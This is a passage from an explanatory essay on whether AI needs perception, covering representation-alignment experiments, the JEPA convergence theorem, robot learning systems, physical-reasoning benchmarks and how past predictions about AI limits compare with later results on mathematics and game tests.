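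Researchers fitted a rotation on 1,446 words to map directions in Llama 3.1, a text-only model, to directions in Qwen3-VL, which also takes images. They left "dog" and "elephant" out of the fitting. They then subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to Qwen3-VL's vectors for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL answered that the picture showed an elephant. In other tests, they used pictures that showed the same object twice and changed the vectors for only one half. With directions from four language models, three of them text-only, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone 92% of the time. It never did so when the rotation was fitted on wrongly matched words.

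Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures and text together, which could explain why its arrangement resembled a language model's. Murphy and Brostow therefore tried 19 image classifiers that had never processed text. Directions from every classifier worked in every language model, and vice versa, but their effect was only 20–23% as strong as that of the receiving model's own direction. About two-thirds of the increase went to closely related categories. For example, a push towards one breed of dog might also raise the scores of other breeds.

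The method failed with DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from unlabelled pictures. The classifiers had instead learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had chosen. Some of what the classifiers share with language models may therefore come from these human categories rather than from the pictures.

### A theorem and its assumptions

Yann LeCun, who argued with Browning that a system trained on language alone would always fall short of human intelligence, has since helped to prove a version of the hypothesis. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, state conditions under which separately trained models must converge. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns from pairs of inputs that its designers treat as two views of the same thing, such as two descriptions of one scene. Training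 makes the vectors for each pair similar, and a further rule prevents the model from giving every input the same vector. The theorem assumes that:

1. The world has a finite number of possible states.
2. Each kind of data shows every state differently, so no two states share a picture or a sentence.
3. The training pairs for each kind of data connect the same states, with the same probabilities.
4. Each model reaches the best possible solution for the full distribution of data, not just for a limited sample.
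5. That solution is unique, apart from rotation.

If these assumptions hold, then for every kind of data m and every state z,

f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m h(z)

where g_m(z) is the picture or sentence that shows state z, and f_m is the trained model that turns it into a vector. On the right, h is a single arrangement of the world's states that all the models share, and Q_m is a rotation. The proof is short. If every state has its own picture and its own sentence, replacing pictures with sentences only relabels the states. Both models are then solving the same problem and find the same solution.

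The result depends heavily on the second assumption, which means that text leaves nothing out. People who think AI needs perception would reject that assumption. Balestriero and LeCun extend the result to scenes with many possible descriptions, but each description must still identify its scene. They acknowledge that a real caption covers only part of a photograph. They also prove a limit on how far two models can differ when their training pairs don't quite match.

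The theorem does not cover ordinary language models, which learn to continue a text. The beginning of a document and its continuation share an author's style as well as a subject, so Balestriero and LeCun expect such models to align with vision only partly. They tested this by training a text model on different descriptions of the same picture. The model had 109 million weights and scored 0.184 on the original Wikipedia test. The best ordinary language model they evaluated scored 0.154, though it was about 660 times larger. On the same collection of texts, training on such descriptions needed 42 times fewer examples than next-word prediction to reach the same agreement.

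The experiment shows that the choice of training pairs can matter more than size. It is weaker evidence of what language alone can do, because information from vision reached the text model indirectly. The model learned from the pairs which texts described the same picture, and an image-captioning model had written two of the three texts for each picture. Even with this information, the text model shared fewer than two neighbours in ten with the vision model.

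### Structure and grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière objected to grounding words in other words because many different networks of words could be coherent. Similar structure in language and vision models reduces this problem. Suppose you have a map of a country with every town marked but none named. If you also have an ordinary map of the country, you can probably work out which town is which from the distances between them. You might need one or two names to get started, especially if the towns are evenly spaced.

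Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in an idealised setting, averages and correlations can't reveal the rotation that links two models' representations, but a limited number of matched pairs can. Sometimes finer features of how the representations are arranged reveal it without any pairs. In tests with 100 categories of picture, earlier researchers matched vision models to ordinary language models without using pairs, and the right category was among the first five guesses up to 56% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Balestriero and LeCun reached 64% with their own text model. Text therefore contains much of the structure needed to connect words with what they describe, and a system that later gained a camera would not have to learn all of that structure from images.

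However, a researcher who has both models makes the match, and the text-only model has no access to it. A match also doesn't determine what a model's internal states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state becomes active for dogs and for a horse in poor light. It may represent dogs, in which case the horse is an error, or it may represent anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. Two models that both responded this way would agree perfectly, so their agreement doesn't show which reading is right. Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the state does in the system and whether it contributes to success at a task, which is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar structure but rejects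 the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality.

Similar structure can help an AI perform well even if it doesn't settle what the AI's internal states represent. A text-only model that groups sparrows with finches can draw many correct conclusions about both. But telling two species of sparrow apart may depend on faint streaks that aren't described in most captions, and experiments have not yet shown how much of that detail longer or more careful text could supply. Even if a text-only model's concepts were arranged exactly like a vision model's, the text-only model could not determine whether the kettle on your stove was boiling without a report from someone or a connection to a sensor.

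## What do cameras, video and robot bodies add?

A camera pointed at the stove could show whether the kettle is boiling. Some of the strongest critics of text-only models are optimistic about machines because they think text is a poor source of knowledge and engineers can supply a better one. Roboticists were trying to do this decades before chatbots existed, and they found it much harder than expected to make machines see and move.

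### Why chess was easier than walking

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that natural selection has been refining the way animals see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it. Seeing feels easy because we don't notice the work our brains are doing.

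Moravec's paradox is about which abilities are hard to build. Moravec did not think any of them were impossible, and he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought roboticists were making the problem harder than necessary. A typical robot of the time used its camera to build a central model of the room, planned a route in the model and only then moved. Moravec's Stanford Cart stopped to compute for ten minutes or more before each metre. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks described robots made of layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer steers the robot away from obstacles, another makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places. None of them needs a full model of the room, because the robot can always take new sensor readings.

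Brooks's robots moved around real offices at a sensible speed, and one collected empty drinks cans. But a robot that only reacts to what it senses can't compare two ways of picking up a cup before trying either. It needs to predict the results of its actions, and LeCun wants machines to learn to do this from video.

### Counting a child's bytes

LeCun, who left Meta and founded a company called AMI, often compares the amount of text used to train a language model with what a small child has seen. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an early version of the sum. It assumes 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours and has a million nerve fibres leading from each eye:

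text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child's total is about 58 times the total for text, which LeCun rounded to 50. But in the more recent version reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts both totals at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's lead disappears because the estimate for text has gone up and the one for the child has gone down by a factor of ten, as it would if each fibre carried one byte a second instead of ten.

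Bytes also measure storage, not information. A camera aimed at a blank wall for a year would fill many disks, yet one sentence could describe nearly everything it recorded. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive and says this makes it useful for learning, since a system can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. That is a good reason to train on video, but it also means we can't judge how much a learner gets from each source by counting bytes, especially when a sentence in a physics textbook may condense thousands of observations.

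Children born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around using their other senses. Human intelligence therefore doesn't depend on those 10¹⁴ bytes.

Comparing how much language models and children receive gives LeCun better support. Frank (2023) estimates that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as children do. Children may need less because they connect words with what they see and hear. Other possible reasons are that they already have some concepts when they start learning words, and that the people around them respond to what they say. If the first explanation is right, sensory data could greatly reduce the amount of text that a machine needs. But that wouldn't mean there is a level of intelligence that a machine with plenty of text can't reach.

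Whether or not LeCun's forecasts about text models prove correct, his argument does not imply a limit on what machines in general can do. He points out that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can do, but he founded AMI because he thinks different training can change this.

### Predicting less than everything

LeCun argues that training a model to predict the next frame of a video, as a language model predicts the next word, fails. A language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame. If a camera pans across a room, the model can't predict exactly what will come into view. When several outcomes are possible, a model trained to keep its average error small tends to blend them, so a ball that might roll left or right becomes a faint smear in both places.

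LeCun's answer is the JEPA, the architecture for which he and Balestriero proved their convergence theorem. It predicts the vectors that an encoder produces from pixels, rather than the pixels themselves. You know that a dropped bottle of water will fall and perhaps splash, but you can't say where each droplet will land. A good set of vectors would represent the fall without specifying where each droplet lands.

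Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a system of this kind and used it to control a robot arm. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet, divide each clip into small blocks and hide some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors. A predictor uses these to guess the vectors of the hidden blocks.
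3. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the right answers. Training adjusts the weights to bring the guesses closer to them.
4. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. From the present view and a movement of the arm, this predictor estimates the vectors of the next view.
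5. To give the robot a task, they show it a picture of the desired result. The system samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and keeps those that lead closest to the goal. It samples again around the best ones, repeats this ten times, makes the movement it has settled on and looks again.

In symbols, the system searches for the movements *a* that minimise

‖ P(a, s, z) − z_goal ‖

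where z is the set of vectors for the present view, s is the position of the arm, P is the predictor, and z_goal is the set of vectors for the picture of the goal.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. The arms always reached the right position. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved the cup to a new place in 80% and the box in 65%. For the moving tasks, the system received three pictures, two of which showed intermediate steps. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded movements, moved the cup in 15% of trials.

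They also compared their system with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for their system, and never managed to move either object. The comparison favours LeCun's design, although Cosmos was so slow that it could consider only a tenth as many movements. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of such models, cites separate evidence from probes that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct what it was shown, makes its internal vectors useful for choosing actions.

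The system had weaknesses that infants don't have. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model had to infer from the picture alone which way the arm would move. Its errors also built up when it predicted many steps ahead.

### More data and one picture

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a successor. The team trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and measured how abilities changed with the amount of computing used in training. In simulated kitchens, models learned to move the arm to a given position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Learning to move while holding an object took about three times as many, and learning to get round an obstacle took about ten times as many. No model could push an object towards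 a target until training reached about 10²² operations.

The models' prediction error on new scenes followed the formula

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the amount of computing and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E is the error that would remain however much computing went into the same kind of training. The largest models were already close to it, which may look like a ceiling. But when Zholus and colleagues trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and added sharper images, E itself fell. The limit belonged to one way of training and not to machines that learn from video.

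On a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and put it somewhere else in 27%. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2's, but the tests differed because the new model received only a picture of the finished scene and had to work out the steps in between.

Even a little experience with the consequences of actions can help a model that has already learned a lot from pictures and text. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a test in which a robot had to put down one of two cans without hitting a rim. A planner built on a vision-language model succeeded 10% of the time with either can, because it did not predict the collision. Adding a model that predicts what the cameras will show after each action raised success to 70% with one can and 60% with the other. The added model had learned from simulated tasks and only ten failed attempts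 on the real robot.

### From instructions to movements

A vision-language-action model goes directly from camera images and an instruction to movements. Like most current robot models, it doesn't search through possible futures as RoboJEPA does. One of the most capable vision-language-action models is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*).

It begins as an ordinary multimodal model with about 4 billion weights, which has learned from images and text but has never controlled a robot. The developers then train it on robot recordings that pair camera images with the arm movements that followed. They also include videos of people doing tasks, and pictures and text from the web. Much of the robot data shows clumsy or failed attempts. The developers label each recording with its speed, quality and any mistakes, so that the model can learn from bad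 attempts without copying them. At test time, they ask the model for a fast, top-quality performance with no mistakes.

When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, one model breaks the job into steps, such as opening the fridge. A second model produces a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. π0.7 takes in this picture, the instruction, recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network attached to it starts with random numbers and refines them into the next 50 small movements. The robot makes at most about half of these movements before the model takes in new camera images and produces a new set.

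Zholus and colleagues ran two of the company's earlier models on the same tasks as RoboJEPA. These are their success rates:

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |

The models had different training and different kinds of goal, so the table can't show which approach is better. But it is odd to fail at lifting things and succeed at a task that includes lifting them. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" is rare in the recordings used to train the two π models, which mostly show objects being moved from one place to another. If so, the models had the skill but did not connect it with the word. That would be a grounding problem caused by gaps in the data, in a machine that has a camera and an arm.

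### In unfamiliar homes

People can manage in kitchens they have never been in, so the most informative tests use places, objects or tasks missing from a robot's training. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four new kitchens and two new bedrooms, giving it instructions of three to six steps. It followed the instructions much better than its predecessors had. Across their experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time at new tasks or at familiar tasks on a new robot.

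In one experiment, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its recordings of folding came from smaller robots. It succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced operators, who also knew the task from other robots, controlled the same arms remotely and succeeded in 80.6%. The model had not simply copied movements, because it gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, whereas the people in the recordings had used a tilted grip. However, the operators had to use two clumsy grippers, and an adult folding a shirt by hand would hardly ever fail.

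Physical Intelligence's own paper, *π0.7* (2026), reports that its robot only partly completed the task of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, after a few false starts. The robot did much better when a person told it what to do at each step, and after the developers used such sessions for further training, it could manage without a coach. They searched the training data for air fryers and found only two of their own recordings, both of a robot closing one, plus some from a public collection. Whatever else π0.7 had learned about air fryers probably came from web images and text. Language was therefore a useful source of physical skill once the robot had enough experience of its own to connect it to.

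The largest recent test in homes comes from another company, Figure. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model controlled humanoid robots as they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered. The robots had practised these tasks elsewhere. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, or 237 of 420 according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. A version of the model that skipped the first stage of training, on a large collection of data about human behaviour, completed the task in 9% of trials with the same robot and the same practice.

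Figure reported these results itself, and it says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. If the results hold up, they bear on Denning's claim that machines can't acquire know-how that people can't put into words. Nobody wrote rules for making a bed, but the robot seems to have learned something from records of people's behaviour that it could apply to unfamiliar beds. Adding those records raised the success rate sixfold.

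Robot models have done worse on other tests. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5 took meat off a grill in every trial but failed every time at placing cups and at fitting an object onto a square peg, although it had trained on all three tasks. On tasks it had not seen, it succeeded about 24% of the time. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, far more than most others. It averaged 57.4% on a collection of simulated household tasks, 10.8 points above the best earlier method. Home robots now on sale still rely on human help. Buyers of 1X's $20,000 NEO can book a remote expert to supervise it when a task is complicated or new.

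A robot in late 2026 might or might not manage to make a bed, and few people would pay for help that fails nearly half the time. But the results improve with more data, better training and coaching, which is evidence against a fixed limit.

### Tests of physical common sense

Robots can fail because of a weak motor or a badly placed camera, so researchers also test models' understanding of physical events without having them move anything. Many of these tests borrow a method from infant research. Infants look longer at an event that seems impossible, such as a toy passing through a wall. For a video model, researchers can measure surprise as the gap between the vectors it predicts for the next frames and the vectors computed from those frames.

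In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues applied this method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They used pairs of clips from a test called IntPhys, in which one clip is physically possible and the other is not. Without being explicitly taught any physics, V-JEPA had a higher prediction error for the impossible clip in 98% of pairs. Models that predicted pixels did little better than chance.

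That success did not carry over to a harder test. *IntPhys 2* (2025), by Florian Bordes and colleagues, uses more realistic and cluttered scenes to test four principles, including that objects continue to exist when hidden and that solid things don't pass through each other. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while people were almost always right. So the first test may have measured knowledge that worked only in simple scenes.

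Multimodal chatbots had similar trouble with space. *Thinking in Space* (Jihan Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about existing videos of indoor scenes, such as how far the sofa is from the door or which way to turn to reach the fridge. People scored 79% on average, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45%. The gap was much smaller for estimates of size and distance, which people also find difficult. Models did not score higher when they wrote out intermediate steps, which helps them with mathematics.

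Another test uses pairs of nearly identical videos with the same question but different answers. To limit lucky guesses, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combination scored 44.5%, a leading result for a model of its size in 2025. People had scored about 93%, and random guessing would score 25%.

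These scores come from 2024 and 2025 models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. But they show that training a model on images or video doesn't automatically give it a child's understanding of what they show. Every model tested had been trained on enormous numbers of pictures or videos, so their trouble with hidden objects and room layouts more likely came from what they had learned to extract from that data than from a shortage of it.

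### Does sight help with anything else?

Some people who think AI needs grounding expect perception to improve thinking in general, just as infants' early experiences are supposed to support abstract reasoning later. If they are right, a model that has learned from images should also do better at tasks without images.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early comparison of exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision. The differences were mostly small. Both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. With vision, GPT-4 scored 163 versus 161 on the law school admission test, and 163 versus 157 on the quantitative section of the GRE, a graduate school admission test. On two mathematics competitions, the version with vision scored higher in one and lower in the other. Some of the exams include diagrams, so part of any gain may come simply from being able to see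 the question.

Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas ran a cleaner experiment in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024). They trained some small models on captions alone and others on the same captions with their pictures, so that the pictures were the only difference. Pictures helped models learn what words mean when there was little text, but the advantage mostly disappeared as the amount of text grew. Huh and colleagues would predict this, since they expect images mainly to reduce the number of examples a model needs. The result also fits Frank's suggestion about why children need so little language.

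Results from small models may not hold for large ones, and few companies have a reason to train a very large model twice, with and without vision, to check. But the uncontrolled comparisons gave similar results. Of the two related Qwen3 models that rated words, the one without vision did better even on sensory qualities. The language models that agreed more with vision models were also not reliably better at mathematical word problems.

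The effect of web data on physical skills is just as uneven. When Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 without web images and text, its success rate in conditions like those of its training fell only from 83% to 82%. Leaving out recordings from other robots lowered its instruction-following rate from 86% to 74%, and leaving out recordings from other homes lowered it to 66%. Varied physical experience helped with physical tasks, while web data added little, at least in familiar conditions.

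A text-only model therefore seems to lose little on tasks that contain no images. This is some evidence against the view that a lack of vision holds back chatbots' reasoning, and against the hope that training on video will make them better at algebra.

### What the sensors leave out

A critic can accept all these results and still say that a camera only turns light into numbers and doesn't perceive anything. We can't tell from a robot's success rate whether it feels the warmth of the towel it folds. Denning counts that feeling as part of what machines lack, and Searle would add that the robot is only following a program. Better robots can't refute either of them, but for the same reason neither can name a particular chore that a robot couldn't do without feeling.

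A more practical concern is how these systems learn. In Held and Hein's experiment, the kittens that rode in a carriage saw plenty but could not use sight to guide their steps. V-JEPA 2 also learned almost entirely without choosing its own movements. Its million hours of video showed other people's lives, and a person chose the movements in its 62 hours of robot recordings. It could still guide a robot arm to a cup afterwards, so learning to use sight for simple tasks doesn't always require moving oneself. Practice of one's own may matter more for harder tasks. π0.7's training included many attempts that earlier models had made on their own, and its performance fell when the developers left these out.

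Touch is the clearest gap. Thorbecke (2026) writes in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, that knowing every sentence about chopsticks is different from being able to feed yourself. π0.7 folded its shirts with two-fingered grippers, guided by cameras and the positions of its joints, with no sense of touch. It succeeded 80% of the time, which shows how far sight can substitute for touch when handling cloth on a table. Sight would be a poorer substitute for touch when threading a needle or finding a key in a bag.

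Thorbecke also cites a long-running survey of AI researchers. In 2016 they expected machines to fold laundry better than people by about 2022. In 2024 they expected it by about 2030, which was still about six years away.

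## How have predicted limits fared against measured abilities?

The experts who forecast in 2016 when machines would fold laundry were too optimistic. We can also check forecasts of what machines will never do, where a critic made a clear claim on a known date. To judge such a claim, we need to know whether the critic meant the machines of the day or every machine of some kind, and whether the system that later succeeded was of that kind.

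### A chess champion by 1967

In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that by 1967 computers would win the world chess championship and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus ridiculed such forecasts in *Alchemy and AI* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and suggested that AI would soon reach limits it could not pass. In June 1966, The New Yorker reported his view that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess, and also reported that a ten-year-old had beaten the leading program.

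Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, then arranged for Dreyfus to play a program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus's claim had been about the programs of the time. He complained in print that he had not said computers would never play chess, though people sometimes cite the game as proof that he was wrong about that.

Dreyfus was right about the timetable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the date Simon had predicted. But Dreyfus also thought that experts size up a situation instead of searching through combinations of possibilities, and he doubted that programs could match this. Deep Blue won largely by searching about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have described human experts correctly but misjudged what a machine would need.

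### Three plus five

Bender and Koller made a bolder prediction. In December 2019 they prompted GPT-2 five times with the words "Three plus five equals". Four continuations gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five) and the other gave none. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any text-only model.

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic failed almost immediately. In May 2020, two months before they presented their paper, OpenAI published results for GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training text for the three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

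Bender and Koller got similar results when they asked GPT-2 how someone with only a few sticks could escape a bear. One suggestion was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was to place the sticks over your head. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, and GPT-3 had over 200 times as many. Later models gave sensible answers to such questions, so the bad advice was at least partly a weakness of one small model.

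The trials also show why a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. GPT-2 was continuing a text, and several of its responses to the sum read like dialogue from a novel, where a character may well get a sum wrong or change the subject. A different prompt might have produced better answers. Correct answers are stronger evidence of ability, at least when the model gets a long series of new questions right and each has many possible wrong answers.

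In the same paper, Bender and Koller discussed translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translations to connect them. If such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated texts, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their view that meaning can't be learned from form. But they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. On that second reading, their claim about meaning is compatible with any success by a machine, so it doesn't predict what machines will be able to do.

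### An object on a table

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave an example of what he thought a machine could not learn by reading. If you push a table, an object on it moves too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and so even a future "GPT 5000" was "never going to learn about this".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, observed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. LeCun could reply that GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, but text contains many descriptions of coffee that spills when someone bumps a table and luggage that travels with a train. A model can learn from these that objects move with whatever carries them, even if no author ever states it, just as it can learn the order of English adjectives.

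LeCun's example is no longer a good test, because transcripts of the interview are text that explains what happens. Someone testing a new model should change the details, perhaps by asking what happens to the plates when a waiter yanks away the tablecloth.

In the interview, LeCun claimed more generally that text holds only a tiny amount of the information about the world that an intelligent machine needs. One bad example doesn't refute that, but it does show that trying to think of a sentence that states a fact is an unreliable way to judge whether a huge body of text leaves that fact out.

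### A sceptical claim that has held

When LeCun spoke to Fridman again in 2024, he made a claim that has held up better. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him asking why AI systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as any 17-year-old can, or learn in one go to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can. He took this as a sign that their design lacked some kind of learning or reasoning.

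In late 2026 machines still can't do either. Driverless taxis carry passengers, but training them took far more than 20 hours of driving. Home robots still often fail to finish chores in unfamiliar homes. Robots do better in factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. But a production line repeats much the same job, whereas LeCun was asking about learning quickly in new situations.

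The comparison slightly favors the teenager, who starts driving lessons with 17 years' experience of seeing and moving. Even so, LeCun was right about how slowly machines learn physical skills. His claim, like Dreyfus's doubts about Simon's timetable, was about the machines of the day, whereas the claims that failed, about "any pure LM" and "GPT 5000", were about what a whole class of systems could ever do. However, a few famous cases can't establish a general pattern, because people are more likely to retell a prediction that went badly wrong.

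### Research mathematics

Six years after GPT-2 failed to add three and five, developers were testing models on problems that professional mathematicians find very hard. FrontierMath is a collection of such problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The scores below come from different versions of Tier 4, so some cannot be compared directly.

| When | Model | Score | Version |
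|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | About 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The first and last figures come from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the last figure to 98%. Epoch AI published the scores for GPT-5 Pro, in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro, in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The least certain figure is Claude Fable 5's, which comes from a marketing company's blog, Digital Applied (2026).

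According to Digital Applied, Epoch corrected 135 problems across all of FrontierMath and removed 12 more. Models' scores then generally rose while their ranking stayed about the same, which suggests that the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch had already corrected one such error in January 2026, when it regraded a problem because of a fault in its own grading program, according to a change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Part of the jump from 38% to 88% may therefore be due to better marking, but the rise from 5% to 38% happened on the original version.

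OpenAI's involvement is another reason for care. The company funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in an earlier count of Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withholds the other 20. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld problems. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support a suspicion of cheating.

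Tier 4 has no human baseline as simple as a class average. Mathematicians specialise, and few could expect to solve research problems in every field the set covers, so a score near 100% is probably beyond any single person. But each problem has a definite answer that its author already knew, so solving it is different from finding a question worth asking or proving something nobody has proved. OpenAI says its models have begun to prove new results, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected whenever any one link is removed, it has a set of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice.

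### Games without instructions

Mathematics might be an easy case for AI because its written record is so rich. The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests in which remembered knowledge should help much less. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, a player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Players need only very basic concepts, such as the idea of an object.

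When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, at 0.50%. In July, ARC Prize recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

People can solve all the games, but a typical person may not solve every one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains how the foundation arrived at a similar human score of 100% on an earlier test, ARC-AGI-2. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The score therefore describes what people can do collectively.

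Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model works through before it acts:

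| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at no effort than without it at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had shown in July how much the setup mattered for Sol too. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

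The Standard harness is the right one for comparing one company's model with another's. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare a model with people, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. But the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months doesn't depend on the adapter.

ARC Prize also counted how many actions players needed. It tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI, a prediction that held for about six months.

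Astra wrote notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game, recording where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle fights and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Together, these programs are a world model in a fairly literal sense, built during the game. The human testers had no such tools, so their results aren't comparable with those from this trial.

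Astra's efficiency here is compatible with LeCun's point about the dishwasher. A game move has an exact, immediate result, whereas a plate can slip and a robot may not be able to tell why. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### Finishing a whole job

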